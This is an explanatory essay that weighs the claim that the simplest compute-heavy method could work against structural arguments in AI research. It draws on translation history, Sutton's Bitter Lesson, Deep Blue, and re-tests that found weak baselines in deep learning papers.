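# Do the simplest approaches usually work in AI research? Weighing "the dumbest thing could work" against structural arguments

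## What does it mean to say that the simplest approach could work?

AI researchers and forecasters often argue that the simplest available method, given enough computing power, may do a job that seemed to require clever design. Others reply with structural arguments, which start from how a method is built and conclude that it cannot do the job. The dispute matters for predicting when machines will gain a new ability, because it is easier to forecast when there will be enough hardware and data than when someone will have a necessary new idea.

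Machine translation illustrates both sides. Until about 2016, the standard method was phrase-based. Software matched the words of many sentences with the words of their translations, collected a table of phrase pairs, and assembled output from the table with help from a separate model of fluent text. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) describes such a system as many small components that engineers tune separately. In *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014) took a much simpler approach, training two neural networks as one system on 12 million English–French sentence pairs, with no phrase table or alignment step. One network took in the English sentence word by word and turned it into 8,000 numbers, and the other produced French from those numbers.

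Sutskever and colleagues measured the result in BLEU, an automatic score for how closely a translation matches a human one. They compared their neural system with a phrase-based baseline, which scored 33.30. A baseline is normally the simpler method, but here it was the more elaborate one. A single copy of the neural system scored 26.17, which rose to 30.59 when they reversed the word order of every English sentence. Five copies working together, also with reversed sentences, scored 34.81. The best phrase-based system of that year scored 37.0. So the simple method beat the baseline but not the best engineered system, and it needed both the reversed sentences and the five copies to beat the baseline.

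A crude approach is the simplest method a competent researcher would try first, run with as much compute and data as are available. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. Sutskever and colleagues used eight graphics processors for about ten days. An engineered approach has several purpose-built parts, or knowledge of the task that its designers put in. A crude approach with one addition falls between the two. The addition is a single small change that removes a specific obstacle, such as reversing the sentences. An ablation is an experiment that removes one part of a system to see how much that part contributed. Removing the reversal lowered the score by more than four BLEU points.

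### Senses of "simple"

"Simple" can mean that a system has few parts, that its designers built in little knowledge of the task, that it is the first thing one would try, or that its description is short. People switch between these meanings without noticing because the properties often go together, though they don't have to.

A simple approach may be one that takes little code, but counting lines of code leaves out what the program depends on. Clark (2017), in *Google shrinks language translation code from 500,000 to 500 lines with AI*, reports second-hand, from a talk by Google's Jeff Dean, that the old translation system had about 500,000 lines of code and the neural one had 500. Clark warned that the short program probably relies on billions of lines of supporting infrastructure. The data is a bigger omission. Bahdanau and colleagues list the text available for the English–French task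 in 2014: 61 million words from the European Parliament, 421 million from the United Nations, 5.5 million of news commentary and 362.5 million that others had crawled from the web. Human translators had written much of that text at public expense, for purposes unrelated to AI. A few hundred lines of code can turn it into a translator, but nobody could rebuild the translator from the code alone. Schuster (2017), in *Moving to Neural Machine Translation at Google*, gives about 300 million sentence pairs for a training run, which for English–French was only 15% of the data available. He also lists data cleaning among the improvements that are boring but necessary.

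Counting parts is no easier, because the number depends on who is counting. Google's production system, which Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016) describe in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, was one network trained end to end, and Schuster calls its architecture simpler than the old one. But it also had attention (a mechanism that gives the output stage access to every source word), a scheme for splitting rare words into pieces, a correction for sentence length, and a penalty for translations that skip part of the source. Stacking more layers is about the crudest improvement there is, yet Wu and colleagues found that it worked well only up to four layers, barely at six and very poorly beyond eight. Their remedy was the "residual connection", a single addition that makes a layer pass on *m* + *x* instead of *m*, where *m* is the layer's output and *x* is its input. The whole system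 could be counted as one part or a dozen, and a person who wants the simple method to have won will tend to count it as one.

The amount of knowledge built into a method is a separate measure of simplicity. This knowledge is called inductive bias, meaning the assumptions that make a learning method prefer some solutions before it has seen any data. A phrase-based translation system, for example, assumes that sentences can be split into phrases that can be translated and put back together. Sutskever and colleagues claimed that their system made "almost no assumption about problem structure". This is nearly right, though their network still learned links between nearby words more easily than links between distant ones. That is their best guess at why reversing the source sentences helped, since it put the opening words of a sentence and its translation close together. A method can be short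 and still depend on built-in knowledge. The rule that French adjectives usually follow their nouns fits on one line but consists entirely of knowledge about the task. In *Deep Learning to Solve Challenging Problems*, Dean describes the opposite case, where removing human knowledge requires more machinery. He writes the current recipe as "ML expertise + data + computation" and asks whether the expertise could be removed. His candidate replacement was a controller that proposed network designs, had each one trained and tested, and repeated the cycle some 20,000 times.

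Whether a method is "the first thing one would try" depends on the researchers and their equipment as much as on the method. Bahdanau and colleagues cite a neural approach to translation from 1997, and Wu and colleagues write that early end-to-end attempts had limited success. The idea was unlikely to work on the hardware of the 1990s, but by 2014 it was a reasonable place to start.

### Possibility, frequency and the race

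Someone who says that the dumbest thing could work may mean that a crude approach could succeed, that crude approaches usually succeed, or that a crude approach will succeed before an engineered one does. Much of the confusion in these arguments comes from defending the first claim and then drawing conclusions that require the second or third.

The claim that the simplest approach could work is the easiest to establish, because one success is enough. The score of 34.81 established it for translation if the bar was a standard phrase-based system, but left the question open if the bar was the best system of 2014. Refuting the claim is much harder. A failed attempt is evidence against the method only at that scale, with that data, and as those researchers implemented it, and the limited success of the early attempts was little guide to the 2014 result. Only an argument that covers every version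 of the method could refute the claim. The claim is also weaker than it sounds, because a forecaster needs to know how likely the method is to work, and "could work" is compatible with a probability of 3% or 60%.

A claim about how often the simplest approach works needs a denominator. Someone has to choose a list of problems before knowing the outcomes, give the crude approach a serious try on each, and count the failures along with the successes. People usually cite Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) for this kind of claim, but a list of famous successes has no denominator. *Fine-grained human evaluation of neural versus phrase-based machine translation* (2017) reports a small count that does have one. In the 2016 round of an annual translation contest, teams entered neural systems in nine language directions, and human judges rated them significantly better than the phrase-based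 systems in eight. The count would have included any losses, and it does include one direction without a clear win. But nine directions of one task are far from nine independent problems, and "neural" doesn't mean "crude", so the count supports little more than the claim that neural systems usually beat phrase-based ones at translation in 2016.

Claims about which approach reached a goal first need dates and a fixed definition of the goal. If the goal is a useful public translation service, the engineered approach won, because Google was running a phrase-based system before it had a neural one to launch. If the goal is the translation quality of 2016, the neural approach won. Wu and colleagues report that human raters found 60% fewer errors on average in the neural system's output than in the old system's, though on isolated simple sentences. An approach can therefore reach a useful result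 later than its rival and still replace it. The replacement also happened sooner than planned, as Schuster records an expected time to launch of three years and an actual time of 13.5 months. Some of those months went on engineering that claims about simplicity leave out, such as cutting the time per sentence from ten seconds to 0.2 with better algorithms and custom chips.

The race claim is usually the one that matters for timelines. It also has the least evidence of the three, because histories of a field seldom record how close the losing approach was to working when the winning one succeeded.

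### Where the slogan came from

The wording comes from programmers. In *The Simplest Thing that Could Possibly Work*, an interview with Venners (2004), Ward Cunningham, who invented the wiki, describes writing programs with Kent Beck in Smalltalk, a language that made quick experiments easy. If they got stuck for more than a minute, Cunningham would ask, "Kent, what's the simplest thing that could possibly work?" They would then write something plain, perhaps a search that checked every item in turn, and look at it on the screen. Cunningham says explicitly that he wasn't asking what they knew would work. Sometimes the code worked and sometimes they had to write more, but either way they were no longer stuck.

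In the 1990s the question became a rule of Extreme Programming, a style of software development that relies on short cycles and constant testing. Wells (1999), in *Simplicity is the Key*, tells programmers to always do the simplest thing that could possibly work. Cunningham thought the advice lost something as a command, because people then worry about whether their choice really is the simplest. In *simple not easy*, Ron Jeffries, another Extreme Programming advocate, writes that he "perverted" Beck's question into an order. He adds that simple steps are always worth trying and are guaranteed to fail sooner or later.

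Programmers also found "simple" ambiguous. On the Cunningham's wiki page *Do The Simplest Thing That Could Possibly Work*, Alistair Cockburn objected that "simplest" has no metric. Tom Stambaugh wanted to distinguish the simplest thing from the first and the easiest, because a design often takes years to reach its simplest form. The page about the rule on Jeffries's site, *Do the simplest thing that could possibly work*, also excludes "the most stupid thing" and anything that clearly can't work, a limit that the AI version drops.

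The original saying advised programmers what to try first and didn't predict that it would succeed. It was good advice largely because a programmer who writes the plain version finds out within minutes whether it passes its tests. In AI, a crude approach may be the most expensive experiment available, and if it fails, the researcher can't easily tell whether the approach cannot work or the run was ten times too small. The advice therefore carries over to AI only where a cheap small-scale trial gives evidence about how a large one would turn out.

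### Structural arguments

A structural argument derives a limit on what a method can do from how the method is built. The clearest examples are close to proofs. *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015) notes that word order is essential in translation. A method that keeps only a tally of the words in a sentence therefore cannot translate reliably, because "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" give it the same input. More data won't help, because the tally doesn't record word order.

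Most arguments of this type are looser. The 2014 networks encoded every English sentence, whatever its length, as 8,000 numbers, so it seemed that long sentences would not fit. Sutskever and colleagues were initially convinced of this, and were surprised when their reversed-sentence networks had little difficulty with long sentences. Bahdanau and colleagues made the same argument about fixed-length lists in general and built the attention mechanism to avoid the problem. Adding it to their smaller network raised the score from 17.82 to 26.75, and performance no longer fell as sentences got longer. The fixed length was a real weakness, but it did not make the larger system fail, and adding attention fixed much of the remaining problem.

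The same question applies to engineered methods. In *neural network models and google translate*, Stevens gives sentences in which the right French word for "bow" depends on context, and asks whether pure phrase-based models could ever handle another hard case.

### Terms from language models

Pretraining is the first stage of training a language model, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text. Dean describes an older variant in which a model first fills in blanks in a large body of text, then trains on a small amount of data for each task. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding its attempts rather than by showing it examples of correct output. Wu and colleagues used it to improve their translator's BLEU score. The score rose, but human raters saw no benefit, so BLEU was the wrong reward.

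A chain of thought is the intermediate text a model writes before its answer. A scaffold, sometimes called a harness, is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions and controls when it is called. For a book-length translation, a scaffold might split the text into chapters, call the model on each and keep a list of how it has rendered the characters' names. Scaffolds again make it hard to judge simplicity by counting parts, because whether one pretrained network inside ten thousand lines of hand-written control code is a simple approach depends on whether the code is counted.

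## Does the bitter lesson say that simple methods win?

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) claims that general methods that make use of computation are the most effective in the end, and by a large margin. This claim is about how methods perform when they get more compute. A complicated method can also improve greatly with more compute, so the essay gives less support to "the dumbest thing could work" than people who quote it tend to assume.

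### Sutton's argument

Sutton starts from the falling price of computation. A researcher who treats compute as fixed has few ways to improve a system except by adding human knowledge of the task, so most researchers do that. But in slightly more time than a typical project takes, far more compute becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake the rest. Sutton allows that a researcher could pursue both approaches, but he thinks they conflict in practice because time spent on one is lost to the other, people get attached to their approach, and built-in knowledge complicates a method in ways that make it harder to scale.

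He rests this on four observations about the history of AI:

1. Researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems.
2. Doing so always helps in the short term, and it is satisfying.
3. In the long run progress by this route levels off, and the built-in knowledge even gets in the way.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from an opposing approach that scales up computation through search (trying out many possibilities) and learning.

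Sutton concedes that built-in knowledge always helps at first, which is a problem for anyone who cites the essay in an argument about timelines. It implies that an engineered system will often be the first to reach a given level, the opposite of the claim that simple methods win the race. Sutton also doesn't say how long the engineered system's lead lasts. Michael Nielsen, a science writer who calls himself an outsider to the field, complains that "ultimately" could mean five years or a hundred.

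Sutton's cases are chess, Go, speech and vision. In Go, researchers spent years building human knowledge of the game into programs to avoid search, but the programs that succeeded used large-scale search and learned by playing themselves. In speech recognition, DARPA, the US defence research agency, sponsored a competition in the 1970s. Entrants that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract lost to hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of unseen states that produce sounds with certain probabilities. In vision, early systems looked for edges or used hand-designed descriptions of image patches, and neural networks replaced them.

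Speech and vision also show that built-in knowledge is a matter of degree. In the 1970s, hidden Markov models relied on less built-in knowledge than the alternatives, yet deep learning later beat them with even less. The winning vision networks still contained some knowledge because they used convolution and certain invariances, as Sutton grants. Convolution applies the same small filter at every position in an image, which builds in the assumption that a dog looks the same on the left as on the right. In a May 2026 lecture covered by The Tech (2026), Sutton said he wanted an agent's mind that "contains nothing specific to the world", a stricter standard that his vision example doesn't meet.

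Sutton uses the word "simple" as praise only once in the essay, when he calls the search-based approach to chess simpler than the alternatives. Elsewhere he applies it to what he wants researchers to give up, which is simple ways of thinking about space, objects, other agents or symmetries. He used the word more loosely in *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, when he said that "simple basic principles are winning the day". He meant search and learning, which researchers once called "weak methods" because they didn't use human knowledge.

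In May 2026 Sutton posted a 26-word version of the lesson. Paraphrasing it in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he said researchers shouldn't let human knowledge distract them and should work on methods that scale with computation. He added that they still need "fancy algorithms", as long as those scale too.

### Deep Blue

Sutton's first case is Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It is a good test of his account because its builders wrote down what they did. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) explains the basic method, which Claude Shannon outlined in 1949. The program considers every legal move, every reply to it, and so on. If it could follow every line to the end of the game, it would score a win as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, then work backwards. A position would get the highest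 value among the positions that can follow it if the computer is to move, and the lowest if the opponent is.

That would be a truly crude chess program, and it would play perfectly, but no computer could finish the calculation. Real programs stop after a number of moves and estimate who is ahead with an evaluation function. The programmers put their knowledge of chess into that function.

Deep Blue had 480 custom chips and searched about 200 million positions a second. An earlier version was tied with Kasparov after four games of their first match, in 1996. Kasparov then worked out its weaknesses and won the last two games easily. "Computation speed alone apparently didn't suffice," Hsu writes. For the rematch, his team's first priority was to put as much adjustable chess knowledge as possible on the chip, with speed second. More software work could have made the machine two to four times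 faster, but the team worked on its chess knowledge instead. They also changed the evaluation function's weights between games.

Nielsen says Deep Blue's evaluation function had roughly 8,000 features, many of them drawn from expert analysis of games that earlier versions had lost. One concerned rooks, which are strong on a column with no pawns in the way. If the pawn in the way could leave the column by capturing an enemy pawn, the rook got about half the credit for an open column. Deep Blue's builders considered that rule critical in the second game of the rematch. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) list five reasons for the victory: the search chip, the parallel hardware, an emphasis on extending the search, a complex evaluation function and a database of grandmaster games. The last two contained human chess knowledge.

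The search was sophisticated too, though in a way that suits Sutton's argument better. A program needs only one good reply to a move to reject it, so a method called alpha-beta pruning skips the other replies. If each position offers *b* moves, a full search to depth *d* examines about *b*^*d* positions, while alpha-beta examines about *b*^(*d*/2) when it looks at the best moves first. The same effort therefore searches about twice as deep. Hsu estimated that alpha-beta sped up a search of 40 billion positions by a factor of up to 40 billion. Alpha-beta contains no knowledge of chess and saves more work as the search gets deeper, so it is a good example of a sophisticated algorithm that scales.

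Deep Blue was crude only compared with programs that tried to imitate how people think about chess. Sutton is right about the long-term trend. Hsu says that early programs emphasised imitation, and that Chess 4.5, a program of the late 1970s, first showed that hardware speed might be more fruitful. But the machine that beat the champion was an engineered system, and its designer thought that more speed alone would have left it open to the same defeat. Nobody can say how much of the improvement came from knowledge, because the team revised the whole chip between the matches and each match lasted only six games. Nielsen guesses, while admitting he has no evidence, that Deep Blue would have trounced a 1997 version of the later programs that taught themselves chess.

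### The Big Blob of Compute

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, reached much the same view as Sutton before the essay appeared. In February 2026 he described it to Patel, in *Dario Amodei*, as "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", the title of a document he dates to 2017. (He also recalls that OpenAI's first GPT model had just come out, which would make it 2018.) The hypothesis is that clever new techniques matter little and only a few things matter much. He thinks he listed seven:

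- the amount of raw compute
- the quantity of data
- the quality and distribution of the data, which needs to be broad
- the length of training
- an objective function, the score that training tries to improve, that can keep scaling
- two items on normalisation and conditioning, which keep the network numerically stable so that training doesn't break down

Only raw compute, data quantity and training time are plainly matters of scale. Improving the "quality and distribution" of data can take a great deal of work. Amodei's own example is the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. GPT-1 was trained on a narrow body of fiction and generalised poorly. For GPT-2, OpenAI collected pages that Reddit users had linked to, so those users had in effect worked as unpaid editors.

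The labs now also pay for practice material. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, an essay by Patel, describes a supply chain of companies that build reinforcement learning environments, in which a model practises tasks such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. When Patel pressed Amodei on this, he answered that the aim is to gather enough variety for the model to generalise, as with text, and that nobody is trying to cover each skill. This can be tested by checking whether a model also improves at applications it didn't practise on. If it doesn't, the environments are in effect a way of building in skills by hand.

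Numerical stability can determine whether scaling works at all. The residual connections that let Google's translation team stack more layers would fall under conditioning on Amodei's list. So the hypothesis allows for one addition to the crude approach, and perhaps several.

The hypothesis risks being unfalsifiable, because a supporter can attribute any trick that works to better data quality or stability. But it does rule out the need for a separate method for each ability that seems to demand one. For example, Amodei recalls that people used to work on reasoning as a separate problem from language models, and his hypothesis implies that reasoning didn't need its own method.

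### Whose knowledge?

Anna Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, separates two readings of Sutton's essay: a hard reading, that scale is all you need, and a soft reading, that approaches relying on human knowledge have historically lost to those relying on computation. She doubts that many researchers in her field, natural language processing, seriously hold the hard reading, since large language models still make factual errors and confuse the text they are given with instructions. Even Amodei, whose view is closer to the hard reading than most, lists seven factors. Sutton's essay supports only the soft reading.

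Rogers argues that the soft reading applies only to the knowledge of the people who build a system, because Sutton was writing about them. It doesn't cover the people who wrote the training text, and large language models use far more of their knowledge than any hand-built system did. She thinks the comparison with chess and Go misled people. A program can generate unlimited games using only computation, choose which positions to learn from, and treat every result as equally reliable. Text, however, has to be written by someone, and its quality depends on why they wrote it. Researchers also choose training data to raise scores on particular benchmarks, which Rogers compares to the old practice of writing rules by hand, with hundreds of sampled examples replacing each rule.

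Rogers argues in her slides that text written by models can teach a model the form of a summary or of a question with its answer, but can't supply the facts. She concludes that models unavoidably depend on people wherever they have to capture human knowledge itself. This is convincing for the customs of a profession or last week's news, but much less so for mathematics and programming, where a model can produce attempts and a computer can check many of them, as in a game. Amodei reports that performance in those two fields rises steadily with the amount of reinforcement learning.

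### One lesson, opposite forecasts

Sutton himself has doubts about language models, for a reason close to Rogers's. He told Patel that they clearly use massive computation but also build in lots of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from experience (by acting and seeing what happens) to overtake them, which would be another instance of the bitter lesson. In his Sequoia Capital interview, he called language models both a positive and a negative example of the lesson, because they allowed enormous scaling at first but are then limited by the finite supply of human text.

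He rejected synthetic data as a solution, calling it "a big mistake", because any simulated world is tiny compared with the real one. Khurram Javed, his former student and co-founder, added that people still have to decide which synthetic data is good. Sonya Huang, one of the interviewers, objected that the newest self-driving companies train mainly in simulation and that this works well. Javed replied that engineers had to build each simulator and then keep correcting it against real roads. That is a reasonable account of where the effort goes, but it implies that simulation can work when a company is willing to pay for the engineers.

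Patel suggested a compromise to Sutton, which was to start with a language model and then let it learn from experience. Sutton agreed that nothing in principle rules this out, but said that in every earlier case, starting from human knowledge had turned out badly in practice. He suggested that people get locked into their approach, though he called this speculation.

Amodei draws the opposite conclusion from what he calls basically the same hypothesis. He told Patel that he was 90% confident of "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years, and he expects to get there by scaling pretraining and then reinforcement learning on top of it. He grants that models need far more text than a person ever reads, but guesses that this doesn't matter. Amodei sees human text as data, which is one of the things to scale, while Sutton sees it as human input and thinks any method that depends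 on human input will eventually stall. The bitter lesson can't settle which of them is right, because the methods that lost in Sutton's original cases used knowledge that researchers had mostly written into their programs. Both men have a stake in the answer, since Amodei sells language models and Sutton has co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn from experience.

A forecaster who says only "I believe the bitter lesson" has therefore said little about whether language models will keep improving. Sutton also told Patel that the lesson was an observation about 70 years of history and needn't hold for the next 70.

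### Objections

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to the original essay within days. In *A Better Lesson*, he argues that deep learning still relies on human ingenuity, but in different places. People design the network to recognise an object anywhere in the picture, choose the training procedure, and collect and label the images. One of his examples is a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. A person wouldn't make that mistake, because people know that stop signs are red and see the colour as red in any light. Brooks says that teaching a network this through labelled images builds in knowledge just as much as programming it directly would.

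Brooks is right that the effort moved, and counting only lines of code would miss it. But labelling is a different kind of work, because a person can label a thousand stop signs without knowing how the eye corrects for the colour of the light, whereas a programmer who builds in that correction has to understand it. Labels give the machine the answers and leave it to find the method, which is most of what Sutton was asking for. The first reader to comment on Brooks's post thought both men were right and suggested building in knowledge that excludes wrong solutions without excluding correct ones, but added that it isn't at all obvious how to do so.

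Brooks also wanted researchers to count the total cost, including power, and warned that computation was no longer getting cheaper as fast as it used to. Nielsen accepted the slowdown but guessed that specialised chips and other improvements could make computation a million times cheaper over the next few decades. He also expected companies to spend far more on training. His reply deals better with the concern that progress will stop than with the concern about cost.

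Chess shows why a method's computing requirements matter. *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* (2025) describes how Leela, a program that learned from the rules alone by playing itself, lost its lead to Stockfish, which had a fast, carefully engineered search. The Stockfish team trained a network hundreds of times smaller than Leela's best and added it to their existing program, which now runs on a phone. The essay presents this as evidence against Sutton, and it does show that the bigger network needn't win. But Stockfish improved by replacing a hand-written evaluation function with a learned one, so the example also partly supports the bitter lesson.

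The same essay points out that Sutton's cases all have plentiful data and a clear objective. A chess game has a winner, and a transcript either matches the speech or doesn't. Most organisations struggle to say what they are trying to achieve, and people learn to game whatever measure is chosen. The essay responds to Ethan Mollick, who thinks that a company that can define good output and supply enough examples could train AI agents without understanding its own processes. Most of the difficulty is in meeting those two conditions. Amodei replies that training on tasks with checkable answers already improves models on tasks without them. Still, he is not completely confident, and he cites planning a mission to Mars, making a fundamental scientific discovery and writing a novel, all of which are hard to check.

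In some fields the built-in knowledge is exact. Nielsen quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer, who says that some problems in particle physics are close to hopeless for standard deep learning but become workable when researchers build in the symmetries of the physics. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind agreed, and suggested that the bitter lesson applies more where knowledge is weak or hard to express in mathematics. This conflicts with Sutton, who lists symmetries among the things to leave out. Sutton could answer that a network would learn the symmetry with enough compute. Cranmer thinks the data and compute required might grow exponentially, in which case the network could learn it too late to be useful.

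Nielsen also doubts that Sutton's cases are a fair sample. Nobody uses deep learning to build an operating system or a pocket calculator, and in factoring large numbers, better algorithms based on human understanding have contributed far more than faster hardware. If "AI" means the problems that hand-written methods handle badly, then excluding these examples because they aren't AI leaves a sample in which those methods do worse by definition.

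## How often does a simple method match a complicated one in a fair test?

Estimating how often simple methods work requires a set of tasks chosen without regard to how well a simple method would do on them. In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026) chose 36 prediction tasks this way from articles that presented a deep learning method and were published since January 2024 in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals. The tasks include predicting how well a compound dissolves and where in a cell a protein ends up. For each task, Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 5 wrote one program to make the same predictions. The team repeated this five times per task and compared the median result with the published one.

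They measured "simple baseline strength", the share of the deep learning method's advantage that the baseline recovers:

strength = (*B* − *T*) / (*D* − *T*)

*B* is the baseline's score, *D* is the published score of the deep learning method, and *T* is the score of a trivial predictor, such as one that always guesses the average of the training data. A strength of 0 means the baseline is no better than the trivial predictor, and 1 means the baseline matches the deep learning method.

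One task is to infer the forces a person's fingers exert from electrodes in the muscle. The trivial predictor's error is 5.59 and the published network's is 1.95. The automatic baseline's strength was 1.01, which corresponds to an error of about 1.91:

(1.91 − 5.59) / (1.95 − 5.59) = −3.68 / −3.64 ≈ 1.01

The minus signs cancel, so the formula also works for errors, where lower is better.

The baseline matched or beat the deep learning method on 12 of the 36 tasks. Its median strength was 95.5% and its mean was 85.7%. The mean is lower because the baseline's strength was below 50% on six tasks. The mean also leaves out 23 of the 180 attempts, in which the program crashed before making predictions. Counting those as zero lowers the mean to 79.6% and doesn't change the median.

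A baseline with a strength of 95.5% can still make much larger errors than the published method. Another task is to predict the energy needed to pull a cluster of metal atoms apart. The trivial predictor is off by 913 units on average and the published method by 41. A baseline with a strength of 95.5% would be off by about 80, nearly twice the published error. So 12 out of 36 is the better figure for how often a simple method matches a complicated one.

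### How simple were these baselines?

Claude was asked for "a reasonable baseline model", with no mention of simplicity. The restrictions were supposed to keep the program simple. It could use only four ordinary processor cores, with no graphics processor or pretrained weights, and had 30 minutes to run. Of the 157 programs that produced a score, 85 used gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. But 47 used PyTorch, a standard toolkit for neural networks, so some of the "simple" baselines were neural networks.

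The study therefore tests whether a method that uses few resources can match one that uses many, and we can infer little from the baselines' failures about how a crude approach would do at scale. On nine tasks, Ellington and colleagues also let Claude keep revising its program for up to five hours, a small test of how elaborate the software around an AI agent needs to be. Mean strength rose from 0.88 to 0.96, but with so few tasks the difference wasn't statistically significant.

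The baselines also had help. Claude may have seen the papers or their data during pretraining. It read a description of each task, and at least 23 of the 36 descriptions included the published score. The score provides a target but reveals none of the answers, and an audit found no sign that the 36-task programs used it. Advice about the task may have mattered more. The description of the finger-force task included advice to build a separate model for each person and direction of movement. In a follow-up experiment without the description, the baseline's strength on that task fell from 1.01 to 0.15, so most of its success there apparently depended on one piece of advice from people who had studied the problem.

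The six weakest tasks all supplied raw sequences, text descriptions of structures, or atomic coordinates, while other tasks supplied tables of ready-made features. This fits the structural argument, because a method that treats its input as a list of unrelated columns cannot easily represent which atoms are near each other. But several tasks with the same kinds of input had results at or near 1, and each of the six weak tasks also had at least one crashed attempt, so the type of input is at most part of the explanation. None of the 36 tasks was to predict the structure of a protein, which is deep learning's best-known success in the field.

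### Re-tests in single fields

Researchers have run comparisons like this for years, one field at a time. Ellington and colleagues cite a 2019 study of recommender systems, which choose the products or films to show a user. The researchers in that study could reproduce seven neural methods, and simpler rules of thumb could often beat six of them. In 2023, another group found that single-layer linear models beat the Transformers it tested at long-term forecasting on nine datasets. (The Transformer is the network design behind today's language models.) The same problem turned up in biology soon afterwards, despite these warnings.

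Biologists can switch a gene on or off in a cell and measure how the activity of thousands of other genes changes. Predicting these changes instead would save a lot of laboratory work, and several groups have built large networks for this, some pretrained on data from millions of cells. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested seven deep learning models. One test used experiments that had activated 100 genes singly and 124 pairs of genes. The models trained on all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the other 62 pairs. This was done for five random splits.

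The main baseline simply added the effects of the two genes. If activating gene A raises a reading by 2 and activating gene B lowers it by 0.5, the baseline predicts that activating both will raise it by 1.5. It uses no data on pairs, yet every deep learning model had a substantially larger error.

This win could mean little, because addition can never predict an interaction between genes, where their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. Interactions are the reason to study pairs, but only 5,035 of 124,000 readings (about 4%) showed one, so a method that ignores them will do well on average. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues therefore tested separately whether the deep learning models could find the interactions. None did better than a baseline that predicts no change from an untreated cell.

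Another test covered genes that nobody had perturbed in the training data. No deep learning model consistently beat a linear model, or even the average of the training results. The only method that consistently won was a linear model pretrained on perturbation experiments in a different type of cell. Pretraining on large collections of ordinary cells helped very little, so the results depended partly on the kind of pretraining data.

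The original papers included baselines, but some were easy to beat. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* compared its model with an earlier deep learning model, a prediction of no change, and a linear method that spreads effects through a network of genes. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found that the linear baseline for another model, scGPT, appeared to predict no change for any gene whose perturbation wasn't in its training data.

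Other groups have since reached similar conclusions. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), at the drug company Pfizer, report in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* that a simple baseline beats the leading deep learning models. *Systema*, which covers ten datasets, reports that simple averages perform comparably to existing methods. But a review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, notes that newer benchmarks have found measures on which the large pretrained models do better, and concludes that "the jury is still out". Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also used only four datasets, all from cancer cells. The safest reading is that, by 2025, the complicated models had not justified their added complexity on the measures their own builders used.

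### When the strong baseline is the engineered one

McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed research that uses neural networks to solve the equations of fluid flow faster. They found 76 papers that claimed to beat a standard numerical method and checked whether each followed two rules. The first is to compare the methods at equal accuracy or equal running time. A standard solver can run faster at lower accuracy, so it is unfair to time it at high accuracy against a less accurate neural network. The second is to compare with an efficient solver for the equation in question. Of the 76 papers, 60 broke at least one rule.

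They then re-ran ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the standard solver won seven. In one highly cited case, a claimed speedup of up to a thousandfold shrank to sevenfold. In another, a network reported to be 12 times faster was actually 35 to 500 times slower. The papers that followed both rules tended to claim smaller improvements.

The standard solvers contain a great deal of knowledge about the equations, built up by specialists over decades, so the neural network is the closer of the two to a crude approach. Results like these are therefore poor evidence that simple methods win, though people sometimes cite them that way. In both kinds of re-test, a new method looked better than it was because its rival had been set up badly. This helps us judge how far to trust claims of progress, but it helps much less in judging whether crude or engineered methods are better.

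### Optimizers for language models

Weak baselines also affect research on language models. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) describes an attempt to replicate seven papers that claimed reinforcement learning had improved models' reasoning. The replicators didn't find the improvements, because the papers had reported much lower scores for the original models than others had.

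The most careful comparisons are of optimizers, the rules for changing a network's weights after each batch of training data. The standard optimizer, AdamW, scales the change to each weight separately, based on the size of that weight's recent gradients, which measure how the error would change if the weight changed. The best-known challenger, Muon, adjusts all the weights in a layer together, as a matrix. Replacing AdamW with Muon is a small change that leaves the rest of the training recipe the same, so comparing them tests whether a single addition is worth having.

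Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) noted in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* that many papers claim speedups of 1.4 to 2 times over AdamW. They suspected that AdamW had been tuned less well than the optimizers it was compared with. Changing only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a small model, which could account for an entire claimed speedup.

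Researchers tested eleven optimizers, including AdamW, on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They tuned each optimizer by varying one setting at a time and keeping any change that clearly helped, until nothing improved. They defined the speedup as the amount of data AdamW would need to reach a given loss (prediction error), divided by the amount the other optimizer needed. The largest speedup was 1.4 times, on small models, and it fell to about 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size the gain no longer showed up on benchmarks, where AdamW averaged 67.15% and Muon, one of the other optimizers, averaged 66.98%.

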